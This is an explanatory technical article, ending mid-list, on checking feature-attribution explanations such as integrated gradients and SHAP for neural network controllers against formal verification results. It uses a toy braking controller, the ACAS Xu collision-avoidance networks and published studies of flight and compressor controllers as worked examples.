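# Checking feature-attribution explanations of neural network controllers against formal specifications

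## Neural network controllers, formal specifications and feature attributions

A neural network controller uses a trained neural network, rather than rules written by an engineer, to choose a machine's actions from its sensor readings. Researchers have built such controllers to keep cars at a safe distance from the traffic ahead, balance pendulums and issue collision warnings to aircraft. They can perform very well, but nobody can tell from reading a network's thousands of weights what it will do in a state outside its training data. Two kinds of tools address this problem. Feature attribution methods score how much each sensor reading contributed to a particular action. Formal verification tools prove that a controller meets a precisely written requirement or find an input on which it fails.

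Engineers who have both a proof and an attribution for the same controller will naturally compare them. Suppose a verifier has proved that a car brakes whenever the gap ahead is short and the closing speed is high, and an attribution gives large scores to exactly those two readings. The results seem to support each other, but it is less clear whether the match is evidence that the controller is reliable or shows only that the attribution method works.

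### What a controller computes

A controller, also called a policy, is a function from the observed state to an action, and each of its inputs is a feature. Engineers often train neural controllers by reinforcement learning. The network acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a reward, a number that rates the outcome. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions leading to more reward over time become more likely. The designer therefore specifies the behaviour only indirectly, by choosing the reward.

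Other networks are trained to imitate an existing controller. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compares verification tools on twelve control problems. In one of these, the network learned to drive a simple vehicle by imitating a conventional controller that plans ahead by optimisation. How a network was trained matters little for checking it, since verifiers and attribution methods both work on the finished network.

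Much of the verification literature deals with ReLU networks. Each node in such a network takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result on if it is positive; otherwise it passes on zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early and influential paper on verifying these networks, write the values of layer i as

V_i = ReLU(W_i V_(i−1) + B_i), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

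W_i holds the weights and B_i the biases. The output layer usually omits the ReLU so outputs can be negative. For a fixed set of active nodes (those above zero), the network computes a linear function. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with one piece for each pattern of active and inactive nodes that some input produces.

A single node is enough for a working example. Controller A brakes a car on the basis of two features, the gap g to the car ahead and the closing speed v, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its braking command is

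u = max(0, v − g),

which is one ReLU node with weight +1 on v, weight −1 on g and no bias. The car counts as braking when u ≥ 0.3. With g = 0.1 and v = 0.6 the command is 0.5 and the car brakes; with g = 0.6 and v = 0.7 it is 0.1 and the car does not. Nobody would install controller A in a real vehicle, but anyone can check a claim about it with pencil and paper.

### Specifications and the search for a counterexample

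A formal specification, or property, has the form "for every input in region P, the output lies in region Q". Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call the two parts the precondition and the postcondition. The property must hold for every input in P, and P normally contains infinitely many, so no amount of testing can cover them all.

Controller A has this specification:

g ≤ 0.2 and v ≥ 0.5 imply u ≥ 0.3.

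In words, the car brakes when the gap is short and it is closing fast. This holds because v is at least 0.5 and g is at most 0.2 everywhere in the region, so v − g is at least 0.3. The ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so u ≥ 0.3. The command is smallest at the corner g = 0.2, v = 0.5, where it is exactly 0.3 and there is no margin.

A verifier reaches the same conclusion by searching for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition, the equations of the network and the negation of the postcondition. For controller A, such an input would need g ≤ 0.2, v ≥ 0.5 and u < 0.3. If the node is active, then u = v − g, which is at least 0.3, a contradiction. If the node is inactive, then v − g is zero or less, which the precondition rules out. Since neither case is possible, the verifier returns UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable", which means that the specification holds. If the precondition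 had instead required only v ≥ 0.4, the verifier would have returned SAT with a counterexample such as g = 0.2, v = 0.4, where the command is only 0.2.

The files that verifiers read use the same inverted logic. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each specification file defines what a counterexample would be, and a tool proves the property by showing that none exists. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) gives the file language the formal syntax and semantics that its first version lacked. These matter because a proof is of little use if two tools can read the same file as two different requirements.

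The example with one node had two cases to examine, but a network with n nodes can have 2^n. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can solve the worst case efficiently. Practical tools avoid examining most of the cases. Reluplex, the tool their paper is named after, lets a node temporarily break the ReLU rule while it looks for a solution, then repairs the violation. It splits a node into active and inactive cases only when repeated repairs fail. Its developers often found that after it had split on about a tenth of the nodes, the bounds it had derived determined which case applied to each of the others.

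Other tools compute an outer estimate of everything the network can output over P. If the whole estimate lies inside Q, the property holds. If part of it falls outside, the result may be inconclusive, because, as *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out, that part could belong to the network's real outputs or to the error in the estimate. A tool that could establish only u ≥ 0.25 for controller A would have to answer "unknown", even though the specification is true. A tool can also run out of time before reaching a verdict, which is more likely when proving a property than when refuting it. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan, 2019) notes that a search can stop at the first counterexample, while a method that bounds the outputs has to account for the entire input region.

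A counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than a claim that none exists. Anyone can run the network on the counterexample, but the claim depends on the verifier's code and arithmetic being correct. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers for speed and acknowledged that their tool therefore had no guarantee of soundness, meaning that a reported proof could be wrong. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples from eight of thirteen tools. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had one such result against 3,164 solved instances, so the risk with a mature verifier looks small, though not zero. The organisers name independently checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

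### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard real example is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a new airborne collision avoidance system. Its developers first computed scores for the possible advisories by solving a decision problem under uncertainty, and stored them in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for existing avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training neural networks to approximate the table. These controllers therefore learned to reproduce scores an optimiser had already computed, rather than learning by trial and error in a simulator.

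The system uses 45 networks, which together need less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. The previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks applies. Each network outputs five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

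Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching, and requires that "clear of conflict" should not have the lowest score. In logic, with distance in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, it is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960
imply y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

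A heading difference close to π means the aircraft are flying in nearly opposite directions. The verifier searches this region for a state in which the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four scores. Reluplex found no such state in any of the 42 networks to which the property applied, taking about eleven minutes per network on average.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Result for Katz and colleagues |
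|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1500 | Proved on 41 networks, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the highest (worst) score | Proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead, approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than own aircraft | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 |
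| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved on 1 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timeout on 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample on 1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right" | "Strong left" | Proved on 1 |
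| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 |

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Reluplex took about 110 hours on property 1 alone, for the 41 networks it settled. The 2026 competition tested the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Three tools decided every instance, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Time is no longer the main obstacle for a controller of this size, but it still is for larger networks. On a set of 60 deliberately difficult queries about image classifiers, the best tool settled 38.

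### Open-loop and closed-loop properties

Every property in the table is open-loop, meaning that it concerns a single evaluation of a network and includes no model of how aircraft move. The proof of Property 3, for example, guarantees that the network will not report a clear path, but it does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. At the lowest speeds the property covers, the two aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away. They would meet in less than a second, and a strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees per second.

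A closed-loop property covers whole runs of the controller together with a model of the system it controls, called the plant. At each step, the controller reads the plant's state and acts, and the plant's state then changes. One of the problems in the comparison by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues involves a controller much like controller A. A car is following another at a safe distance when the lead car suddenly slows down, and the tools must prove that for the next five seconds the gap never falls below 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The network outputs a new action every tenth of a second, so the proof has to track a whole set of possible states through fifty decisions and the motion between them, and any imprecision in the estimate at one step carries over to the next.

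Whether a property is open-loop or closed-loop depends on what it covers, not on the software that proves it, and an open-loop tool can sometimes prove a closed-loop property. One benchmark in the 2026 competition combines the control policy, the equations of motion and a learned function that marks certain states as safe in a single network. The verifier checks that one step from any marked state leads to another marked state. If it does, a run that starts in the marked set can never leave it.

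Controller A has no plant model, and its specification is open-loop. Checking a statement such as "the gap never reaches zero" would require a model of how braking changes the closing speed.

### Feature attributions and three separate questions

A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to one output of the network. For controller A in a given state, it would be two numbers, one for the gap and one for the closing speed. Many methods measure contributions against a baseline, a reference input representing a neutral or uninformative state, so changing the baseline can change the scores. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe attribution methods as heuristic estimates, and contrast them with explanations that identify a set of features sufficient to guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. An attribution usually concerns one input, while a specification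 covers a region of inputs, and this difference alone means that comparing them requires care.

Three questions are easy to confuse. Is the explanation true of the network? Does the network satisfy the specification? Does the specification capture reliable behaviour, meaning behaviour that is acceptable in actual use?

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network computes. A controller that violates its specification can still have a perfectly faithful explanation. Suppose someone changes controller A to u = max(0, v − g − 0.1). An explanation in which a higher closing speed increases braking and a larger gap reduces it is still correct, but at g = 0.2 and v = 0.5 the command is now 0.2, which violates the specification. Conversely, a method that gave the gap no weight would misdescribe the original controller A, but the proof that the controller meets its specification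 would still hold.

The verifier checks whether the network satisfies the specification, and the original controller A does. This result cannot show whether the specification was the right one. *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* makes the usual engineering distinction between verification, which checks a product against its design specification, and validation, which checks that the design meets its users' needs.

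A failed property can reflect a poor requirement or a faulty network, and the ACAS Xu results include both. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The requirement was stricter than good behaviour required. Property 8 also failed, but its counterexample exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the table it was supposed to reproduce, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The verifier returned SAT in both cases, so people who knew the system had to determine whether the requirement or the network was at fault.

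A specification can also require too little. With a gap of 0.05 and a closing speed of 0.3, controller A issues a command of 0.25, which does not count as braking, even though the car is almost touching the one in front and still closing on it. The specification allows this because it applies only at closing speeds of 0.5 or more.

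## Computing attributions for a controller

Before computing an attribution, an engineer must choose the quantity to explain, the baseline to compare it with and the method for dividing the difference from the baseline among the features. Each choice can change the scores, even for the same network in the same state. It is best to record the choices before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to keep trying settings until the scores look right.

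### Choosing what to explain

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. Feature attributions usually explain a single action, but they can be computed for several different quantities.

Controller A outputs one continuous command, u, so u is the obvious quantity to attribute. A network that picks from a list of actions usually outputs one score per action, as an ACAS Xu network does for its five advisories, and each score has its own attribution. To explain why the network advised "strong left" rather than "weak left", an engineer can attribute the difference between those two scores.

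The label of the chosen action is a poor target for attribution. Many methods average the output over several states, and if the advisories are numbered from 1 to 5, the average of advisories 2 and 5 is 3.5, which is not an advisory. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) criticise earlier studies for attributing the label, and attribute the probability of each action instead. For policies that sample a continuous action around a computed mean, they attribute the mean.

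An engineer may care more about what an action leads to than about the action itself. Reinforcement learning usually measures outcomes by expected return, the average total reward a controller collects from a given state onwards. Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), explains behaviour and outcomes separately. It assigns credit to each feature using a Shapley value, which is the average change in a result when that feature becomes known.

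Their example is a vehicle that navigates by road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. If the vehicle follows the arrow whenever it can see one and otherwise picks a turning at random, seeing the arrow raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. In an explanation of the action, the direction therefore scores 0.5 and the distance scores 0. But the road to the left is an equally long route to the destination. The expected return is 8 whichever way the vehicle turns, so both features score 0 in an explanation of the outcome.

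At the second junction the arrow points left, and a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. The arrow again contributes 0.5 to the probability of the correct turn. The expected return is now 9 with the arrow and 4 without it, so the arrow's direction contributes 5 to the expected return. A feature can therefore have the same influence on two actions even when only one of them affects the result. Similarly, an attribution of controller A's braking command can show that the command depends on the gap, but not that the command prevents a collision.

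SVERL also treats predictions of the return as a separate target. This matters because many training methods produce two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the return, and it is easy to run an attribution tool on the wrong one. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect player draws from every position it can reach, so the predicted return is always zero and every square scores zero. In a position where the player must block two opposing marks, explaining the outcome instead gives those marks the highest scores. Beechey and colleagues found several earlier studies that applied attribution to the estimated return, and they warn against reading such scores as explanations of behaviour.

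### Choosing a baseline

Most attributions divide the difference between the output in the current state and the output at the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, suggests a black image as the baseline for image networks and notes that most networks have some baseline at which the output is close to zero.

For a controller, several baselines can satisfy that advice. Controller A's command is 0.6 at g = 0.1 and v = 0.7, and at least three baselines look reasonable for explaining it. One is an open road, with g = 1 and v = 0, and another is the middle of both scales, with g = 0.5 and v = 0.5. The third is g = 0 and v = 0, the closest equivalent of a black image, which describes a car that is touching the one in front but not closing on it. The command is zero at all three, so requiring an output near zero does not narrow the choice.

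The engineer has to choose a baseline that gives a useful comparison. For a braking controller, it is sensible to ask why the car is braking now when it would not brake on an open road. Few people would want to know why it brakes harder than it would when touching the car ahead.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient is the simplest attribution and needs no baseline. The score of feature i is the partial derivative

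∂f/∂x_i,

the rate at which the output f changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. Whenever controller A's node is active, the gradient is −1 for the gap and +1 for the closing speed. It has these values at g = 0.1 and v = 0.7, where the car brakes hard, and also at g = 0.6 and v = 0.7, where the command is only 0.1.

When the node is inactive, both scores are zero. At g = 0.8 and v = 0.7, the command is zero because the gap is large, and shortening the gap to 0.1 would raise the command to 0.6. The gap's gradient score is still zero because a very small change in the gap would not activate the node.

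Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the current input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient between these two points, and the method multiplies it by the feature's value at the input minus its value at the baseline.

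For controller A with the open-road baseline, the points on the line are g = 1 − 0.9α and v = 0.7α. The node receives v − g = 1.6α − 1, which becomes positive at α = 0.625. The gradients are therefore zero for the first 62.5 per cent of the line and −1 and +1 for the remaining 37.5 per cent. This gives

IG_g = (0.1 − 1) × (−1) × 0.375 = 0.3375
IG_v = (0.7 − 0) × (+1) × 0.375 = 0.2625.

The scores add up to 0.6, which is the change in the command between the baseline and the current state. This is an instance of the completeness axiom. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) writes it, for an attribution A of a function F, as

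Σ_i A_i(x, x′, F) = F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness puts the scores in the same unit as the controller's output. A score of 0.3375 for the gap means that the gap contributes 0.3375 to the braking command, and an engineer can compare this with the threshold of 0.3 at which the car counts as braking. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) describes the axiom as a complete accounting of the change in the function's value.

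The other axiom that matters when comparing attributions with proofs is the dummy axiom, under which a feature that has no effect on the function gets a score of zero. Integrated gradients satisfies it because the gradient of an unused feature is zero everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input. But a feature with a score of zero can still affect the function. For example, Controller A uses the gap, yet the gap's score is zero if the baseline is g = 0.1 and v = 0, because the gap is then the same at the baseline and the input. The closing speed gets all 0.6.

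### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let val(C) be the output when only the features in the set C are known. With n features, the score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ val(C ∪ {i}) − val(C) ],

where the sum runs over every set C that does not contain i. The formula is easier to understand as an average over orderings. Reveal the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature i appears, and average that change over every possible order.

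Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies the following four axioms. The scores add up to the total change, and a feature gets a score of zero if it never changes val. Two features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores, and the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the scores for each game.

The difficulty is in defining val. *ReShap* (2026) points out that a trained policy is generally undefined for partial inputs, and that crude masking of features can put the network in states unlike any it met in training. The simplest definition fills in each missing feature with its baseline value. For controller A and the open-road baseline, this requires four evaluations:

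- Nothing known: g = 1, v = 0, command 0.
- Only the gap known: g = 0.1, v = 0, command 0.
- Only the closing speed known: g = 1, v = 0.7, command 0.
- Both known: g = 0.1, v = 0.7, command 0.6.

If the gap comes first, it adds 0 and the closing speed then adds 0.6. In the opposite order, the closing speed adds 0 and the gap adds 0.6. Each feature therefore scores (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.30.

With the baseline in the middle of the scales, the gap alone gives a command of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the closing speed alone gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The scores are

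φ_g = ½ [(0.4 − 0) + (0.6 − 0.2)] = 0.40
φ_v = ½ [(0.2 − 0) + (0.6 − 0.4)] = 0.20.

The same calculations for all three baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Shapley, gap | Shapley, closing speed | Integrated gradients, gap | Integrated gradients, closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road (g = 1, v = 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3375 | 0.2625 |
| Middle of both scales (g = 0.5, v = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
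| All zeros (g = 0, v = 0) | −0.05 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.70 |

Every row adds up to 0.6 for both methods, and every score is correct by its own definition. Yet across the table, the gap ranges from the more important feature to an equally important one to a slight reason to brake less. The scores in the last row are negative because they compare a gap of 0.1 with no gap, which is less safe.

The two methods agree for the middle baseline because the network is linear between that baseline and the input. They differ for the open-road baseline because they evaluate the network at different states. The Shapley calculation uses only the corners, where neither feature can cause braking without the other, so it splits the credit equally. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal and gives the gap more credit because it changes by 0.9, while the closing speed changes by 0.7. *A Survey of Safety and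 Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the claim that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying certain desirable axioms, and Shapley's theorem makes a similar claim for Shapley values. Both claims can be true because the axioms differ, but a uniqueness theorem does not show which axioms suit braking controllers better.

The scores change again if we explain the decision to brake instead of the size of the command. Suppose the output is 1 when u ≥ 0.3 and 0 otherwise, with the middle baseline. The gap alone is enough for braking, since 0.4 exceeds 0.3, but the closing speed alone is not, so the Shapley values are 1 for the gap and 0 for the closing speed. The controller still depends on closing speed despite the zero score, since the car would not have braked at a closing speed of 0.3. Integrated gradients fails on this output because the gradient is zero everywhere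 except at the jump, so both scores are zero and completeness no longer holds.

### How conditional SHAP credits an unused feature

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used family of methods, and a Python package, for computing Shapley values of model outputs. It usually replaces the single baseline with a set of background states and averages over them. There are two ways to average, and they treat unused features differently.

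Marginal SHAP draws the missing features from the background without regard to the known ones:

val(C) = E[ f(x_C, X_rest) ].

Conditional SHAP averages only over states that match the known features:

val(C) = E[ f(X) | X_C = x_C ].

Suppose the car has a second speed sensor, w, whose reading has zero weight in the network. The background has two equally likely states. One is the open road, with both speed readings at 0 and a command of 0. The other is the current state, with g = 0.1, both speed readings at 0.7 and a command of 0.6. The average command is 0.3, which leaves 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 to divide among the features.

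In the conditional version, any single reading shows which of the two states the car is in, so the value rises from 0.3 to 0.6 as soon as one feature is known. The first feature in each ordering gets the whole increase of 0.3. Each feature comes first in a third of the orderings, so each scores 0.1, including w, the sensor that the network does not use. In the marginal version, learning w never changes the average, so w scores zero, and the gap and the closing speed score 0.15 each.

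Beechey and colleagues make the same point with the function f(X₁, X₂) = X₁, where the unused X₂ gets a non-zero conditional score if it is correlated with X₁. They still prefer the conditional version for most purposes. Marginal averaging can feed the network impossible states, such as one speed sensor reading 0.7 while the other reads 0, and they argue that the network's response to these has no clear meaning. They add that trained networks tend to use every available feature to some degree, so unused features are rare.

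The marginal version better matches an open-loop specification, which also covers combinations of readings that never occur on the road. The conditional version could give w a score of 0.1 even if an engineer has a proof that w cannot affect the command, because the score describes what w reveals about the state rather than what the network computes. The engineer could mistake this score for evidence contradicting the proof.

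### Reading control laws from a flight controller

*Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning* (van Zijl, 2022, Delft University of Technology) applies SHAP to a controller flying a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation business jet. One network moves the elevator and another moves the ailerons and rudder, each with a single hidden layer of ten nodes. Both networks keep learning during flight, but SHAP assumes a fixed function. Van Zijl therefore looked for stretches of flight in which the weights barely changed, froze a copy of the network from each stretch, and applied SHAP to the copy, normally with 200 background states.

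For one instant near the end of training, the calculation starts from an average elevator command of 0.184 degrees, measured from the trim position that holds the aircraft steady. The pitch rate contributes −0.476 degrees, the pitch angle +0.284, the angle of attack −0.062 and the pitch-rate error +0.046. Adding these to the average gives −0.024 degrees, the command the network gave. Van Zijl notes that the starting value changes with the time window that supplies the background states.

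Plots of each feature's SHAP values against its readings were nearly straight lines. This is useful to control engineers because the slope of each line is a gain, the amount of control movement per unit of the reading. Van Zijl concluded that linear expressions could accurately represent what the controller had learned during a simulated 270-second flight with climbs, descents and turns.

The lines might have been straight only because the manoeuvres were gentle. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* (de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, 2023) tests the same type of controller on harder manoeuvres: two pitching tasks just above stall speed and a rolling task with the nose held 13 degrees to one side of the airflow. The SHAP plots were again almost straight.

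They then tested the plots by fitting a line to each feature's SHAP values, adding the lines together to make a linear controller, and feeding it the recorded states. The rebuilt controller's commands were very close to the real ones for the ailerons and rudder, but not for the elevator. In the faster pitching task, the rebuilt elevator commands had the right shape but mostly the wrong values. In the slower task, they lacked an oscillation that was plainly visible in the real commands.

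De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen blamed the changing weights for the gap between the rebuilt commands and the real ones. They had accepted stretches in which no weight varied by more than 10 per cent of the largest weight. The variation reached 7.8 and 7.2 per cent in the pitching tasks, but only 1.9 per cent in the rolling task. When they repeated the analysis on shorter segments, the rebuilt commands came closer to the real ones. The slopes changed from segment to segment, and some lines bent slightly during recovery from a stall. They concluded that the controller uses a nearly linear law and keeps adjusting its slopes.

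The explanation is plausible, but a series of short lines will fit almost any curve better than one long line. Running the frozen network on the recorded states would be a more direct check. If its commands matched the linear controller's but not the real ones, the changing weights would explain the mismatch.

A feature that has the same value in every background and explained state gets a SHAP value of zero whatever weight the network gives it, just as the gap did when it did not move from its baseline. The target for the sideways angle stayed at 13 degrees throughout the rolling task, so its SHAP values were always zero. The researchers took this as a sign that the controller did not rely on the target, which zero values can't show here. To find out whether the network used it, they would have needed background states with other target angles.

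### Ranking the inputs of a compressed-air controller

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) used attributions to judge whether a controller that runs a tool factory's air compressors was fit for use. The controller's inputs are the tank pressure, a short forecast of demand and the current level of each compressor. They trained it in a simulator they had fitted to measurements from the plant. The reward penalised energy costs, excess pressure and switching machines on and off too often.

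They swept the trained controller's forecast demand input from zero to three times the largest compressor capacity, with pressures held fixed. Compressor output rose with demand, in steps when there were several machines to switch on. They also averaged the absolute gradient of each input over 800 random states, and computed SHAP values for 120 test states against a background of 1,024. Pressure was the most important input in every version of the controller, usually followed by the first forecast value. Low pressure raised the output and high pressure lowered it, as an engineer would expect.

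In the version with three compressors and three forecast steps, SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the first forecast value, while the gradient ranked that forecast value above all the compressor levels. This difference does not necessarily mean that either method failed, because a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, while SHAP measures the effect of moving from the background to the current reading, which may be a large change.

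Both rankings average absolute values, which for SHAP prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling out. Beechey and colleagues proved that the signed behaviour scores in SVERL average to exactly zero for every feature over the states a policy visits, because each score is a deviation from the average over those same states. Absolute values avoid this but lose the direction of each effect. Bezold and colleagues also summed the SHAP values across all the compressors, so an input that raised one machine's output and lowered another's by the same amount would appear to have no influence.

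For comparison, they computed SHAP values after only five rounds of training. The level of one compressor now ranked first, above pressure and forecast, and they described this as an incorrect identification of the most relevant input. But a barely trained network may depend most on that compressor level. If so, the attribution was correct, and the odd ranking was useful evidence that something was wrong with the controller.

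On one representative day of recorded factory demand, the simulated controller used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed one and kept the pressure below the limit of 8 bar. Bezold and colleagues concluded that the policy was physically plausible and operationally safe, but called for more work on rare and adversarial conditions before such controllers are fully endorsed for safety-critical use. The attributions support the claim of plausibility but add little to the claim of safety, because pressure could rank first both in a controller that holds the tank at 7.5 bar and in one that lets it reach 8.5 bar.

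### The cost of exact Shapley values

A network with n features has 2^n sets of features to evaluate. Controller A has four such sets, and an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs, has 32. Even with 1,000 background states, an exact marginal calculation for one ACAS Xu state takes only 32,000 evaluations of a small network, so there is little reason to approximate in such cases.

The number of feature sets soon becomes unmanageable for larger problems. Beechey and colleagues described a small version of the game Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as the feasible limit of exact calculation in SVERL. With 36 features, there are almost 69 billion sets. For each set, the conditional version also requires averaging over matching states, and explaining outcomes requires estimating the expected return.

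In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) present FastSVERL, which replaces the calculation with two more neural networks. The first learns to predict the policy's action probabilities when some features are hidden. It does not receive the hidden values, so training pushes its output towards the average over all states that match the visible features, which is the conditional value that the Shapley formula uses. The second network learns to output the Shapley values directly, so once trained it can explain a new state without going through the sets again.

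In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, small enough to calculate the exact answers, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. The networks were also trained on versions with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. Training converged reliably in about the same number of steps for each size. Nobody can compute the exact values for these larger games, so a low training error shows only that the second network has learned to explain the first network's approximations.

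Checking the sum of the scores will not reveal such errors. FastSVERL compares the sum of its estimates with the required change in output and spreads any difference equally over all the features. The scores therefore add up correctly however poor the individual estimates are, and the correction can give a small score to a feature that should have none. Verification methods that prove bounds on SHAP values offer a stronger guarantee for networks small enough for them to handle.

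Beechey and Şimşek also tested a variant that replaces the first network with a single randomly chosen matching state. It halved the training time in their test and was as accurate as training with exact conditional values. For policies that are still learning, like the Delft flight controllers, they updated the explanation networks alongside the policy. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error rose sharply when the policy changed quickly, while ten or more updates kept the error fairly low.

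These experiments all used games and grid worlds with discrete states. Gaps, speeds and pressures vary continuously, so a controller may never visit two states that match exactly on even one feature. The conditional average then requires a model of which states tend to occur together, and Beechey and Şimşek describe learning such a model as a key challenge for their method.

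## Testing whether an attribution is accurate and faithful

An attribution can be wrong in two ways. It has a numerical error if the software computes a different value from the one the method defines, and it is unfaithful if the value is correct by that definition but misleads people about the network. It makes sense to check for numerical errors first, because a faithfulness test means little if the scores are miscalculated.

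### Numerical errors

Software approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a sum over a limited number of steps. For controller A at g = 0.1 and v = 0.7, with the open-road baseline, the exact scores are 0.3375 for the gap and 0.2625 for the closing speed. If the software evaluates the gradient at the midpoints of ten equal steps, the node is active at four of them, or 40 per cent of the line instead of 37.5 per cent, so the scores become 0.36 and 0.28. These add up to 0.64, but the command changed by only 0.6, so the approximation violates the completeness axiom. The error disappears with a thousand steps.

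This check is useless for estimators that force their scores to add up to the correct total, as FastSVERL does. It would also miss a program that swapped the scores of the gap and the closing speed.

KernelSHAP, a widely used SHAP estimator, samples sets of features, fills in the features missing from each set using background states, and fits a weighted linear model to the network's outputs. The model's coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. They can be inaccurate if KernelSHAP samples too few sets or uses too few background states.

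Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the second kind of error on six simulated control tasks, one of landing a spacecraft and five of moving different robots. They explained 1,000 states per task using backgrounds of 1 to 100 states, and compared the results with those from a background of 1,000. When they chose the background states at random, the error shrank roughly with the square root of the background's size. Clustering, which replaces the recorded states with the centres of groups of similar states, gave smaller errors. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they estimated from fitted curves that the error with 100 background states was about 5 per cent of the action's standard deviation with random selection and 1.4 per cent with clustering.

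They concluded that as few as five background states could be enough. They required the error to be well below the spread of the SHAP values. This criterion is adequate for telling a dominant feature from a minor one, but not for ranking two features with similar scores. The reference values were also KernelSHAP estimates, so the comparison could not reveal an error that affected all the background sizes equally.

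### Proved bounds on Shapley values

The controllers in these tasks have between 8 and 27 inputs. The number of feature sets to evaluate grows from 256 with 8 inputs to about 134 million with 27. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) introduced an algorithm called VeriSHAP for problems of this size. It uses techniques from neural network verifiers to calculate lower and upper bounds on each exact SHAP value, often without examining every set.

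The Shapley value φ_i is a weighted average of what feature i contributes to each set of the other features. Let Δ_i(S) be the change in the output when feature i joins the set S. VeriSHAP divides the sets into groups called branches. Each branch treats some features as known and some as missing, and leaves the rest open. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the total Shapley weight of the sets in each branch B. If the branch has settled s features, r of them as known, this weight is Λ_B = 1 / [(s + 1) × C(s, r)], where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from s.
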